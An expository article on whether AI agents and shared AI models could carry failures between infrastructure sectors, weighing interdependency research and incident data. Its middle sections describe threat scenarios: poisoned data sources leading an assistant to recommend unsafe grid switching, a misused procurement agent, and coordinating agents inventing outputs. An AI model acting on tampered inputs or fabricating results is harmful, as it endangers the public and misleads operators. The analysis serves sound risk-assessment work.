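# AI agents and the spread of failures between infrastructure sectors

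## Infrastructure sectors, their control systems and AI agents

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for the systems that supply a country with electricity, water, communications, transport, payments and similar services. United States law limits the term to systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These systems depend on one another, and engineers have studied for decades how failures spread between them. The growing use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, raises the question of whether failures could also spread through the software that controls these systems, as well as through the electricity, water or data they supply to each other.

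### Sectors and operators

A sector is a branch of infrastructure, such as electricity, water, telecommunications, finance or logistics. The US government lists 16 sectors, some of them broad. Its energy sector, for example, includes electricity, oil and natural gas. An operator is the company or public body that runs a particular infrastructure system. A sector can have many operators, as in the United States, where thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives supply electricity. A failure can therefore spread far from one operator to another without leaving the sector where it began.

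### How an electricity utility controls its network

A control system is the equipment, software and staff that monitor and steer an infrastructure system. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual parts. A utility that distributes electricity to a city shows how they work together.

At each substation, sensors measure quantities such as voltage and current and send the readings to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares each reading with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, the device that does the physical work. The actuator might be a circuit breaker or a motor that adjusts a transformer. Engineers call the sensor, controller and actuator together a control loop. The loop repeats continuously, in cycles that last from milliseconds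 to minutes, and much of it needs no outside instruction. For example, a protective relay that detects a fault can usually open a breaker by itself.

The substations are far apart, so the utility also needs a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system to monitor them all from one place. A server in the control room requests readings from the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), stores them in a database known as a historian, and displays the state of the network. Control room staff can then change set points or open and close breakers many kilometres away. Power stations have their own control systems, which exchange data with the SCADA system so that generation keeps pace with demand.

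The utility also has an office network, which it uses to send bills, order spare parts and plan maintenance. Nothing on this network operates a breaker directly. But many utilities have connected it to the control network, for reasons such as giving maintenance planners the historian's readings and letting managers follow the day's operations.

The office network is information technology (IT). The sensors, controllers and control-room systems are operational technology (OT), meaning computing that monitors or drives physical equipment. Office staff can restart a frozen computer and lose only a few minutes, but a restart in a control system may interrupt a physical process, so engineers often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. IT equipment typically lasts three to five years, and OT equipment lasts 10 to 15 years or longer. IT departments worry first about their data, while OT engineers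 put human safety first and the process second. OT engineers also test software updates at length before installing them.

### Why control systems grew up apart

Unlike office computing, early OT ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary protocols (the rules devices use to exchange messages) and had no connection to outside networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, still lists proprietary protocols and the variety of OT products among the obstacles to connecting AI.

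Ownership and oversight also kept the sectors' control systems separate. Private companies own and operate much of the infrastructure in the United States. A water company had little reason to pay for a line into the electricity utility's breakers, and the utility had good reason to refuse one. Each sector also answers to its own part of government. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions* lists the Department of Energy as the agency for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency as the agency for water. Distance was another barrier, because thousands of energy assets are scattered across the country, and an operator that had to rent telephone lines or put up radio links to reach its own field sites set up only those connections.

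The result was siloed control, in which each operator's control system is separate from those of other operators and sectors. Nobody seems to have designed this separation to stop failures from spreading. NIST's history is about the isolation of OT from offices and the outside world, and the separation between sectors' controls looks like a by-product of that isolation and of divided ownership.

The isolation began to weaken well before AI agents existed. *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), reports that utilities started to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Businesses wanted production data in the office, and engineers wanted to diagnose distant faults remotely. Cheap standard networking equipment replaced the proprietary kind, and control systems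 came to run on the same operating systems and network protocols as office computers. According to NIST, this left OT with "significantly less isolation" from the outside world than its predecessors had. Operators responded by putting firewalls and buffer networks between office and plant, and standards bodies wrote rules that divide a control system into zones joined by guarded conduits.

Most of these connections linked an operator's plant to that same operator's office, and from there to the internet. They gave intruders a way in but did not let the water company control the electricity utility's breakers. One part of siloed control, the separation of decisions, could therefore remain even after much of the technical isolation was lost.

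### Four kinds of link between infrastructures

Infrastructures depend on one another even when their controls are separate. *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) gives the standard account of these dependencies. Its four classes of interdependency are now used in teaching. For example, Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions in a course on health care delivery.

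A physical link exists where one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to deliver its coal, and the railway needs the station's electricity. A cyber link exists where the state of an infrastructure depends on information carried by the information infrastructure. For example, a power grid's SCADA system relies on a communications network to carry its readings and commands. Rinaldi and colleagues called this class "relatively new" in 2001 and attributed it to the computerisation of the preceding decades.

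Geographic links come from proximity alone. If an electric line and a fibre-optic cable both hang beneath a road bridge, a fire on the bridge can damage electricity, telecommunications and transport together, even though traffic on the bridge normally affects neither cable. Logical links, the last class, cover all other mechanisms, including human behaviour. For example, cheap petrol can lead more people to drive on holiday, which congests the motorways.

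The classes can overlap, and a link can run one way or both. Rinaldi and colleagues call a two-way link an "interdependency" and a one-way link a "dependency". Petit and Lewis (2015) of Argonne National Laboratory use the same definitions. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) identify the part of an infrastructure that each class of link affects. Physical links affect physical systems by moving resources and equipment, cyber links affect operations and control systems by moving data, and logical links affect management through people's decisions. They complain that analysts have treated the logical class as a catch-all for "human factors" and seldom include it in their assessments.

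### Service dependency and control coupling

Links between sectors can also be divided into service dependencies and control couplings. This division cuts across the four classes and is more useful for studying AI agents. In a service dependency, one sector needs another's output, as a telephone mast needs electricity. In a control coupling, the same software, data, agent or decision steers systems in more than one sector.

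Physical links are service dependencies. Cyber links can be either kind, and the two are easy to confuse. NIST describes a hypothetical failure that begins in the microwave network an electricity company uses to run its SCADA system. Staff can no longer monitor or control part of the grid, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that reaches refineries, water treatment works and pipelines. The failure enters the grid through a control system, but it spreads from one sector to another only through service dependencies. The electricity company loses a communications service, and the waterworks later loses power. In neither case does the sector supplying the service decide how the other should operate.

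As an example of a control coupling, suppose that one program forecasts a city's demand for the next day and uses the forecast both to schedule the pumps at the waterworks and to decide when the electricity utility charges its batteries. If the forecast is badly wrong, the pumps and the batteries both get bad instructions, though neither sector has lost any service from the other. A municipal company that supplies both water and power could create such a link without AI, using an ordinary spreadsheet. The logical class of Rinaldi and colleagues comes close to this, since they liken logical links to a "control schema" that ties an agent in one infrastructure to an agent in another. (By "agent" they mean any component or actor in an infrastructure, not an AI agent.) In their petrol example, however, there is no common controller, because drivers and oil companies each make their own decisions.

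Buffers such as batteries and full water tanks protect much better against a lost service than against a bad instruction. When a service stops, the buffer gives the receiving operator's staff time to respond, and their control system still works. A bad instruction can empty the buffer itself, for example by ordering a full tank to be drained.

### AI agents and shared models

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. CISA defines AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and "initiate autonomous actions" with the help of AI models. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists an agent's parts. A model, usually a large language model, interprets the situation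 and chooses what to do. The developer gives it tools to act with, outside sources of data, a memory and a way of planning several steps ahead. The system also has permissions, which determine what it may read and change.

At the electricity utility, a manager might ask an agent to find out why one district keeps losing power. The agent could query the historian, compare the results with maintenance records, conclude that a transformer is ageing and order a replacement. With wider permissions, it could also change a set point. Even if the model is the same in both cases, the harm a mistake can do depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

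The AI used in infrastructure is often simpler than an agent. CISA maps typical uses onto the Purdue model, a standard layered map of industrial networks that runs from field devices at the bottom to business systems at the top. The operational layers mainly use predictive models, which flag odd readings or estimate when a machine will need repair. Language models are usually in the business layers and may work on data exported from the plant. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT, and ASD's ACSC recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. ASD's ACSC also reports that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but gives no figures for this.

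The word "across" there means that many sectors have agents. The term "cross-sector agent" is narrower and means a single AI agent that can read from or act on systems in more than one sector. An agent with accounts at both a waterworks and an electricity utility is a cross-sector agent, and if it controls equipment at both, it is also a control coupling. Two separate agents, one at each utility, do not count as a cross-sector agent, even if the same developer made both.

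A shared model requires no such access. It is one AI model on which several operators or sectors rely, directly or through different products. Schneider Electric, which sells grid-control software to electricity utilities, has built an AI assistant into that software to help control-room staff troubleshoot, and its platform connects to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for accessing OpenAI's models. Water planners can use *Water Copilot*, an assistant from the International Water Management Institute (IWMI) that runs on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. If a region's electricity utility used the first product and its water authority used the second, the two operators would have different suppliers, and their networks might not be connected. But if both products called the same OpenAI model, a flaw in that model could mislead both operators. This would be a common-mode failure, in which several systems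 fail from one cause.

Two operators in different sectors may rely on the same AI without knowing it. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and CISA tells operators to demand that vendors explain how they have embedded AI in a product and where they host the models. An operator that gets a full answer still doesn't know what operators in other sectors have bought.

The pairing of those two products is hypothetical, but vendors' own accounts show several products and operators relying on the same few AI suppliers. Microsoft's *DTECH 2026*, a company post about an energy industry conference, presents both Schneider Electric and the metering company Itron as building on Microsoft's AI. Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* reports that use of Microsoft Copilot among staff at DC Water, the water utility of the US capital, doubled in a year. These organisations may still use different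 models, since Microsoft offers many. Even if a water utility and an electricity utility used the same model, there would be no control coupling if one used it to draft letters and the other to summarise fault reports. Control coupling would arise only if the model's output steered equipment in both sectors.

Shared models also create service dependencies in both directions. Data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, while the operators that supply them increasingly rely on AI for their core work. A power cut at a data centre could therefore leave a waterworks without its AI assistant even if the waterworks still had electricity.

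## The argument that AI agents remove a barrier between sectors

According to one argument, infrastructure failures used to stay small because nothing steered more than one sector at a time, and AI agents are about to change that. The argument has five premises:

1. Past infrastructure failures mostly stayed within one sector or one operator.
2. They stayed there because control was siloed.
3. AI agents and shared models will connect control across sectors.
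4. Through these connections, one error can reach several sectors.
5. The barriers that remain will not stop the error in time.

The weak conclusion people can draw from these premises is that one error can reach several sectors along new paths. The strong conclusion is that infrastructure failures will become much larger.

The weak conclusion depends only on premises 3 and 4. It involves no comparison with the past, and it would be true even if operators caught every error that took one of the new paths. The strong conclusion depends on all five premises. If failures often crossed between sectors before AI, agents add to an old problem and the change may be modest. If full water tanks and crews who could work valves by hand contained past failures, siloed control could disappear without much effect, because the tanks and crews would still be there. The strong conclusion also depends on an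 unlisted assumption that AI will not prevent about as much damage as it spreads. Operators can use AI to investigate odd readings and sort alarms, which should stop some failures early.

### What the CSIRO review claims

The fullest treatment comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security, covers research on how large general-purpose models, and agents built on them, change the security of critical infrastructure. The paper begins with the observation that engineers secured infrastructure on assumptions that AI now challenges, including segmented networks and decisions made at human speed.

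This is a claim about how engineers designed their defences. It resembles premises 2 and 3 but does not establish what actually stopped past failures. The review leans against premise 1. Thapa and colleagues treat cascades between infrastructures as an "inherited" problem that researchers established long ago, and argue that AI intensifies it.

They define cross-system cascade risk as the possibility that a "local AI-mediated failure, compromise, or misdecision" spreads to other infrastructure systems through technical, informational, organisational, service or supply-chain dependencies. This definition is broader than the argument requires, because the other systems can belong to the same sector and service dependencies count. If an AI error blacked out a city and the water pumps stopped, that would be a cross-system cascade even if no software controlled both power and water.

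### Four ways AI could spread a failure

In an interdependency cascade, one of four mechanisms the review describes, failures pass between infrastructures through the four kinds of link that Rinaldi and colleagues classified, and AI adds further links in software. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a forecast that an attacker has corrupted. The grid operator relies on it and schedules the wrong amount of generation, protective relays disconnect equipment one after another, and several systems fail. This chain starts with an AI error, but a waterworks at the end of it would fail because it lost electricity, which could already happen before AI.

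AI could also make failures spread faster, though agents seem more likely to speed up planning than physical control. An agent might, for example, change a pumping schedule in seconds when two engineers would have discussed it first. The review contrasts physical failures, which it describes as spreading over hours, with AI-mediated ones that could move at the speed of automation. This contrast is too simple because protective relays already open breakers without waiting for staff, so part of a blackout can spread before the control room can respond, even without AI. Language models are also slow by the standards of control systems. For infrastructure that must respond in under 500 milliseconds, one of the review's sources recommends fast rule-based filters that call on a language model only selectively.

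Other authors mention shared-model dependency more than any other mechanism. Thapa and colleagues class it as propagation, but one upstream compromise that affects many operators at once is a common-mode failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that a fault in one widely used model could affect finance, health care and other critical sectors. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that integrating agents into other systems could make cascades broader and harder to predict.

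*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models in connected ways. Buying from different suppliers protects operators against the first but may not protect them against the second. The paper's example of the first is a language model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation. This error affects several sectors, but none of those decisions controls physical equipment.

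Finally, protective systems can amplify the disturbance they are supposed to contain. Thapa and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An attacker can exploit the point at which a protective model changes its decision, or several protective agents can react to one another. The second could cross sectors. Suppose an agent at an electricity utility disconnects a pumping station to relieve a strained grid. An agent at the water company detects falling pressure and starts reserve pumps elsewhere. The extra load strains the grid further, so the first agent disconnects another station, and the shortage gets worse even though both agents are working as intended.

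### Worked examples that stay in one sector

Published scenarios rarely reach a second sector. In the CSIRO review's main example, an electricity transmission company uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's information sources, which leads it to recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator, short of time, accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and delay the repair. Thapa and colleagues name no sector other than electricity in this example, and the error takes effect only because a person approves it.

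Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also use an electricity scenario. One pattern they examine is herding, in which trading agents all move the same way at once and make the energy market volatile. They write that a mistake in an AI-run grid could cause a blackout that brings society to a halt, but in that case the damage to other sectors would come from the loss of power. They say research on the systemic risks of interacting AI is only beginning.

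ASD's ACSC gives the clearest account of one error spreading from agent to agent. In its scenario, a small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them repeatedly replan and pass vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent outputs, which others accept as true. All of these agents belong to one system. An error could spread this way between a water company's agents and an electricity utility's agents only if one company's agents accepted messages from the other's.

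### "Previously disconnected domains"

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) come closest to stating the argument in general terms in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert study for the German Informatics Society. They warn that building AI into infrastructure could allow local disruptions to set off cascading failures across "previously disconnected domains". They call AI systems "hyper-connectors" and argue that one model's biased output can become another's input, and that several systems can interact to produce effects that none would produce alone. Reliance on a few dominant models, they add, exposes otherwise unconnected sectors to the same failure.

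Some control systems were "previously disconnected", but electricity and water have long depended on each other's services. The study is also weak evidence that such cascades happen. It is about environmental harm and combines a narrative literature review with six interviews, which the authors say they did not intend as primary empirical evidence.

Two of the interviews nevertheless bear on the argument. An expert on oil and gas had seen data centres seek direct gas connections, which would create a new link between sectors, though that link would be a service dependency. An expert on waste-sorting robots described a company that had tried to build one model for all kinds of waste but changed its strategy because the model was very expensive to develop and models did not transfer well between sites. This counts a little against premise 3, at least for specialised AI, because different sectors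 are unlikely to share a model that transfers poorly even between recycling plants, although general-purpose language models are much easier to reuse.

### How thin the evidence is

Thapa and colleagues searched for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They sorted these sources into five categories, and a source could belong to more than one. New capabilities for attackers and defenders were covered by 157 sources, ways of compromising AI through its data or suppliers by 65, loss of human control by 40, and organisations' capacity to respond by 35. Only 23 sources, about one in ten, covered propagation between systems. Thapa and colleagues call this evidence "comparatively sparse" and say that AI-mediated cascades between sectors are hard to observe and validate.

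These numbers measure published literature, not incidents, as the review notes. The low count of 23 sources on cascades therefore does not show that cascades are rare. The search terms probably also affected the balance, since they included "attack", "defense" and "supply chain" but not "cascade" or "interdependency". The review included safety failures only where these touched on security concerns such as misuse, compromise or loss of operational control, so it may under-represent ordinary errors that involve no attacker.

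The review cites only five works for the four mechanisms: the 2001 paper by Rinaldi and colleagues, an article on military AI cyber agents, a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, a threat model for AI agents, and a study of fault prediction in linked energy networks. None investigates a real failure that AI carried from one sector to another. The review's wording is cautious in places, as in its statement that AI integration "plausibly introduces new coupling pathways". The *International AI Safety Report* also noted in 2025 that nobody had a reliable method for predicting how failures spread through interconnected systems.

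### What would count for and against each premise

Each premise of the argument needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about AI catastrophes in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that interconnection alone does not establish that a failure will spread, and that anyone who proposes a path must explain both what carries the harm and why the barriers fail.

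Incident databases can test premise 1, that past failures mostly stayed within one sector or operator. Finding that most serious failures affected only one sector would support it. But a failure that stays within one sector can still spread between operators. A blackout that spreads through ten electricity companies, for example, has got past ten separate control rooms.

Premise 2, that siloed control was the reason, is harder to test because siloed control can stop only failures that would otherwise travel through a control coupling. It cannot protect a waterworks from a power cut, for example. The best evidence would come from comparing companies that run water and electricity from one control system with companies that keep them apart. If errors crossed between the two services more often in the first group, that would support the premise. If investigators repeatedly found that batteries,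 spare equipment or manual operation had stopped the failure, that would count against it.

Figures on AI adoption are not enough to establish premise 3, that AI will connect control across sectors, because every sector could adopt AI separately. Access records showing that one agent has permission to change settings in two sectors would be direct evidence, as would proof that one model's outputs steer equipment in both. Evidence that operators keep agents inside their own networks or give them read-only access would count against the premise. Thapa and colleagues recommend such limits for high-risk actions and call them "bounded deployment". Official inventories could miss some connections, however, because staff also use AI tools that their employers have not approved.

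To support premise 4, that one error can reach several sectors this way, investigators would need to trace such an error. They might find in logs, for example, that one wrong forecast changed both a pumping schedule and a battery schedule. Simultaneous trouble in two sectors would not be enough, because a power cut or a cloud outage could explain it. Engineers could also test the premise by putting a known error into a shared agent or model in a simulation of two sectors and checking whether both sectors act on it. The premise would be weaker if local checks rejected the error in realistic conditions, or if the error had no effect on one of the sectors.

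Premise 5, that the remaining barriers will be too slow or too weak, depends partly on timing. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour to effective containment, including detecting the problem, checking and interpreting the alert, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked. The premise holds for a given error if containment takes longer than the error needs to do serious damage in a second sector, and if no buffer or automatic safeguard stops the error first.

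Staff may be slow to detect or stop a faulty agent. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker misuses a trusted procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because the agent had permission for everything it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fixing a model after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations, and Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have fewer chances to intervene in real time. Exercises in which staff isolate a faulty agent and return to manual control before the second sector suffers would count against the premise. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together when they rely on the same communications or information, so staff in these exercises would have to work without the networks and AI tools that had failed.

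## How often past failures crossed from one sector to another

The premise that past failures mostly stayed within one sector or one operator is older than AI agents. PDD-63, the Clinton administration's 1998 directive on protecting infrastructure, described many American infrastructures as historically separate systems with "little interdependence" and warned that information technology was now linking them and making them vulnerable in new ways. Setola, Luiijf and Theocharidou (2016) quote this passage in *Critical Infrastructures, Protection and Resilience* and agree that infrastructures that once had few points of contact have become tightly coupled. Today's argument about AI agents is much the same as the directive's argument about information technology.

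Much of the evidence on how past failures spread comes from a single database that begins in 2005, about a decade after utilities started connecting their systems to the internet. Researchers can therefore use it to test the premise for recent years, but not for the period when infrastructures were most separate.

### A database built from news reports

TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, collects news reports of serious infrastructure failures worldwide in a database that its staff updated daily. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) drew on more than 2,375 incidents. A journal article by the same team, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), used data up to June 2009, when the database held over 4,500 incidents. By 2016 the total had passed 9,550,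 according to Setola and colleagues, one of whom worked at TNO.

In their study of the news reports, van Eeten and colleagues introduced two labels to show which failures caused others, as Rosato, Di Pietro and colleagues explain in *Integrating Resilience in Time-based Dependency Analysis*. An event is "cascade initiating" if it causes an event in another infrastructure, and "cascade resulting" if an event in another infrastructure caused it. If a power cut shuts down a telephone exchange, the power cut is cascade initiating and the exchange's failure is cascade resulting. A burst water main that affects only the water supply is neither.

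Setola and colleagues write that the 9,550 events in the database caused 12,400 infrastructure services to fail "through cascading". That total may include the services that failed first, in which case cascades account for only about 2,850 of the failed services. This reading fits better with the other findings from TNO's data than the literal one, in which each event brought down 1.3 further services on average and cascades were the normal case.

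News reports are also a biased sample. Small failures that an operator repairs overnight seldom make the news, and near misses are even harder to find because operators rarely report them outside their own organisations. A power cut that stops trains is more likely to be reported than one that only affects a suburb's electricity supply. The database therefore probably overstates the share of failures that cross between sectors.

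By contrast, news reports probably understate the length of cascades. A journalist covering a blackout will mention that the waterworks closed, but may never learn that the closure halted a food factory or that shops ran short the following week. News reports can also leave the cause unclear. If a storm leaves a town without electricity or mobile service, a short article may not establish whether the phone masts lost power or the wind damaged them.

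### Short cascades along a few paths

In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) used this material to test the common belief that cascades are rare, unpredictable and potentially catastrophic. They found that cascades are not rare, but most stopped quickly, and they followed a few one-way paths around energy and telecommunications. The "domino effect" of popular accounts, in which each failure triggers the next, was not the usual pattern.

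The two earlier papers by the TNO team reported similar results for Europe. Fewer sectors set off cascades than many theoretical models had assumed, and news reports hardly ever described two-way effects, in which a failure spreads to a second infrastructure and then worsens the original failure.

Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) later summarized media-based statistics in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*. They report that failures rarely affect systems four or five steps down a chain of dependencies. When energy or telecommunications fails, though, the effects mostly do reach other sectors. They consider this reasonable because these two sectors supply so many others directly. For example, a waterworks, a bank and a railway may all depend on the same substation, and if it fails, all three can stop even if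 the failure spreads no further.

Researchers disagree about how predictable the paths of failure between sectors are. Van Eeten and colleagues did not find a wide array of unknown dependencies, and concluded that their results weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. Setola and colleagues instead stress "non-intuitive dependencies". In one of their examples, a freight train carrying chemicals derailed and caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore in 2001. Firefighters let it burn, unaware that a large water main, optical fibres and a power cable ran through the same tunnel. The main burst and the firefighters lost their water supply. Internet traffic slowed and more than 1,200 buildings lost power.

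Luiijf co-wrote both publications, so the difference probably reflects the choice of evidence more than a dispute about facts. Van Eeten and colleagues looked for patterns across a large set of incidents, while Setola and colleagues picked a few striking cases. Both accounts can be true if most cascades follow familiar paths and a few take paths that nobody had considered. The familiar paths deserve planners' attention first, but their frequency doesn't indicate how much damage an unfamiliar one could do.

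### A count for the United Kingdom

*Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (2009) uses about six years of TNO's data on British incidents. Of 125 incidents, 19 spread to another infrastructure, which is 15%, or roughly three a year. Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles wrote the study for three British public bodies and published it through the consultancy Adelard.

The same passage gives a total of 203 British incidents but doesn't explain how this relates to the 125. The 203 may be individual failures, which form 125 incidents when those that caused one another are grouped together. This would fit the study's statistical model, which treats an incident as a tree with further failures as its branches. Alternatively, the team may have analysed only 125 of the 203 incidents. If none of the other 78 spread, the share that spread would fall to 9%.

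The sample is small in either case. If the 125 incidents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share that spread would run from about 10% to 23%, not allowing for bias in what newspapers cover. The figure is good enough to show that a regular minority of reported failures crossed between infrastructures, but too rough to compare one period with another.

Bloomfield and colleagues also estimated how often larger cascades should occur. They fitted a probability model to the data by maximum likelihood, a method that chooses the parameters under which the observed incidents are most probable. They tried two versions, one in which all incidents have the same tendency to spread and one in which each incident has a hidden "size" that makes it more or less likely to spread. In the second version, learning that an incident has already reached another infrastructure raises the estimated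 probability that it will spread further.

The model predicts that the frequency of incidents falls almost exponentially with the number of infrastructures affected, meaning that each additional infrastructure reduces the frequency by roughly the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of incidents reach a second infrastructure, 15% of those reach a third, and so on. Out of 1,000 incidents, 150 would then reach a second infrastructure, about 23 a third and about three a fourth.

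The curve for the largest cascades is mostly extrapolated, since 19 crossings provide little information about incidents that affect five or six infrastructures. Bloomfield and colleagues call the model approximate and no better than the data behind it. They also found that nobody was clearly responsible for collecting such data.

The study's counting rule also matters for the premise. A failure that spreads only within one infrastructure has size 1, however many operators it affects. A failure that passes from electricity to telecommunications and back has size 3, although it involves only two infrastructures. The study can therefore show how often failures left an infrastructure, but not how often they stayed with one operator.

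### Failures that began in telecommunications

The failure of the satellite Galaxy IV shows how much disruption a cascade can cause in a single step. When the satellite spun out of control on 19 May 1998, about 40 million pagers in North America stopped working, according to Setola and colleagues. Hospitals had trouble reaching their doctors, and dispatchers lost a fast way to alert emergency crews. CBS, ABC, CNN and other networks lost their nationwide transmission signals. Without high-altitude weather reports, airlines cancelled or delayed 30 flights from Houston. Drivers could not refuel at petrol stations that could no longer process credit cards. The problems lasted several days, until a replacement satellite took over.

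One fault in telecommunications affected health care, emergency services, broadcasting, aviation and fuel sales. Each depended directly on the satellite's service, and the account mentions no other sector that failed because one of these had failed. The cascade was short when measured by depth, even though it reached at least five sectors.

A fire in deep tunnels under the centre of Manchester had similar effects on a smaller scale. Bloomfield and colleagues report that it severely damaged telephone cables and affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. People could not dial 999, the British emergency number, and the city's ambulance service was also disrupted. Several banks and airlines reportedly lost access to their computer systems, and the mobile operator Vodafone lost part of its network. In the energy sector, Powergen had no website for days, but there was no reported effect on the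 electricity supply.

In 2004, a pipe that supplied a cooling plant broke and flooded a major telecommunications site in Rome. According to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, the water damaged the batteries and kept the backup generators from starting. Telephones in much of the city stopped working for about six hours. The failure also cut communications at more than 5,000 bank branches and 3,000 post offices across the country, and put 70% of the check-in desks at Rome's airport out of service.

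The failure also left the electricity distributor, ACEA, unable to monitor or control half of Rome's power grid. Setola and colleagues write that the city came close to a blackout. ACEA had lost the communications that carried its readings and commands, so the failure reached another sector's control system only through a service dependency.

### Failures that began in electricity

The largest recent case in Europe is the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, described in Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025*. The whole sequence took less than five seconds. At 12:33, generators supplying 2.2 gigawatts disconnected in southern Spain, and voltage rose beyond safe limits in much of the Spanish grid. Automatic defences cut off some customers and some pumped-storage plants, which were using electricity to pump water uphill, but more generators disconnected anyway. The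 lines to France then tripped, which isolated Spain and Portugal from the rest of the European grid, and customers using 31 gigawatts lost power.

Portugal had its power back within 12 hours. In Spain, engineers re-energised 62% of substations within nine and a half hours and all of them within 15 and a half. They restored full supply after about 24 hours. At least eight people died in circumstances related to the blackout.

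The failure spread beyond the operator where it began and crossed a national border before it reached any other sector. The same thing happened in September 2025, when maintenance on two power lines in Mexico set off a blackout in the Yucatán Peninsula. Belize, which was getting 46% of its electricity from Mexico at the time, lost power nationwide. The premise's claim about operators is therefore weak for electricity, because neighbouring companies share one physical grid.

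Other power failures in Power Magazine's survey reached several sectors.

| Power failure in 2025 | Effects in other sectors | Restoration of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, January (storm) | Water treatment plants serving 217,000 households stopped; telecommunications suffered record disruption | Nearly 39,000 customers still without power after more than a week |
| Chile, February (protection system fault) | Santiago's metro, traffic signals and copper mines stopped; internet connectivity fell to 25% of normal | 90% of customers within 24 hours |
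| West London, March (substation fire) | Heathrow Airport closed for more than 16 hours | All customers after about 31 hours |
| Czech Republic, July (fallen conductor) | Prague's metro closed; trams stopped and trains were disrupted | All customers after about five and a half hours |

Chile is the clearest example of a propagated failure, because there was no storm or earthquake that could have damaged the metro, the mines and the internet separately. In Ireland the wind may have brought down telephone equipment as well as power lines, so the loss of electricity may explain only part of the damage. These cases don't show how often failures cross between sectors, because the survey covers only major blackouts. They do show that failures still spread from electricity to other sectors in 2025, as van Eeten and colleagues had found in older data.

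### How far the premise holds

The British data support the premise that most failures, by number of incidents, stay within one sector. About 85% of reported incidents stayed within one infrastructure, and the true share was probably higher, since small local failures are the most likely to go unreported in the news. There is no comparable support for the premise that most failures stay within one operator.

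Failures in the United Kingdom already crossed from one infrastructure to another about three times a year, counting only those reported in the news, and they spread through ordinary dependence on electricity and telephones. Any claim that AI will make such cascades more common has to be compared with that rate.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of damage. Bloomfield and colleagues suspected that the cost of an incident rises faster than the number of infrastructures it affects, because repairs are harder when crews lack power, telephones or passable roads. They had no cost data to test this, but they pointed to the contrast between forest fires in California, which the authorities could handle, and Hurricane Katrina. If they are right, the 15% of incidents that crossed between infrastructures caused much more than 15% of the harm, and a small rise in wide cascades could do more harm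 than a large rise in local failures.

### What older data cannot show

Most published counts come from before 2012, when far fewer operators relied on cloud computing. Even the more recent *Analysis and lessons identified on critical infrastructures and dependencies* (Luiijf and Klaver, 2021) appeared before ChatGPT's release. Setola and colleagues warned in 2016 against relying on historical data alone, partly because information technology keeps changing how infrastructures operate. They added that the most damaging events may be too rare for a few years of records to reveal the dependencies behind them.

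In December 2005, an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England severely affected a nearby data centre belonging to Northgate Information Solutions. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the servers there held patient and admission records for several hospitals, a payroll scheme worth about £1.4 billion and systems for several local authorities. The explosion was an early indication that a shared computing supplier can expose organisations to the same failure even when they have little to do with one another or with the sector where it began.

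Cloud computing has made such arrangements far more common. *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, by Klaver and Luiijf, notes that the companies offering these newer services often fall outside the rules governments wrote for traditional infrastructure operators. Some dependencies are also well hidden, such as electricity networks' need for precise time signals. A flaw in a popular application can also leave many organisations vulnerable at once. Van Eeten and colleagues finished their count long before the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty software update stopped computers in many sectors.

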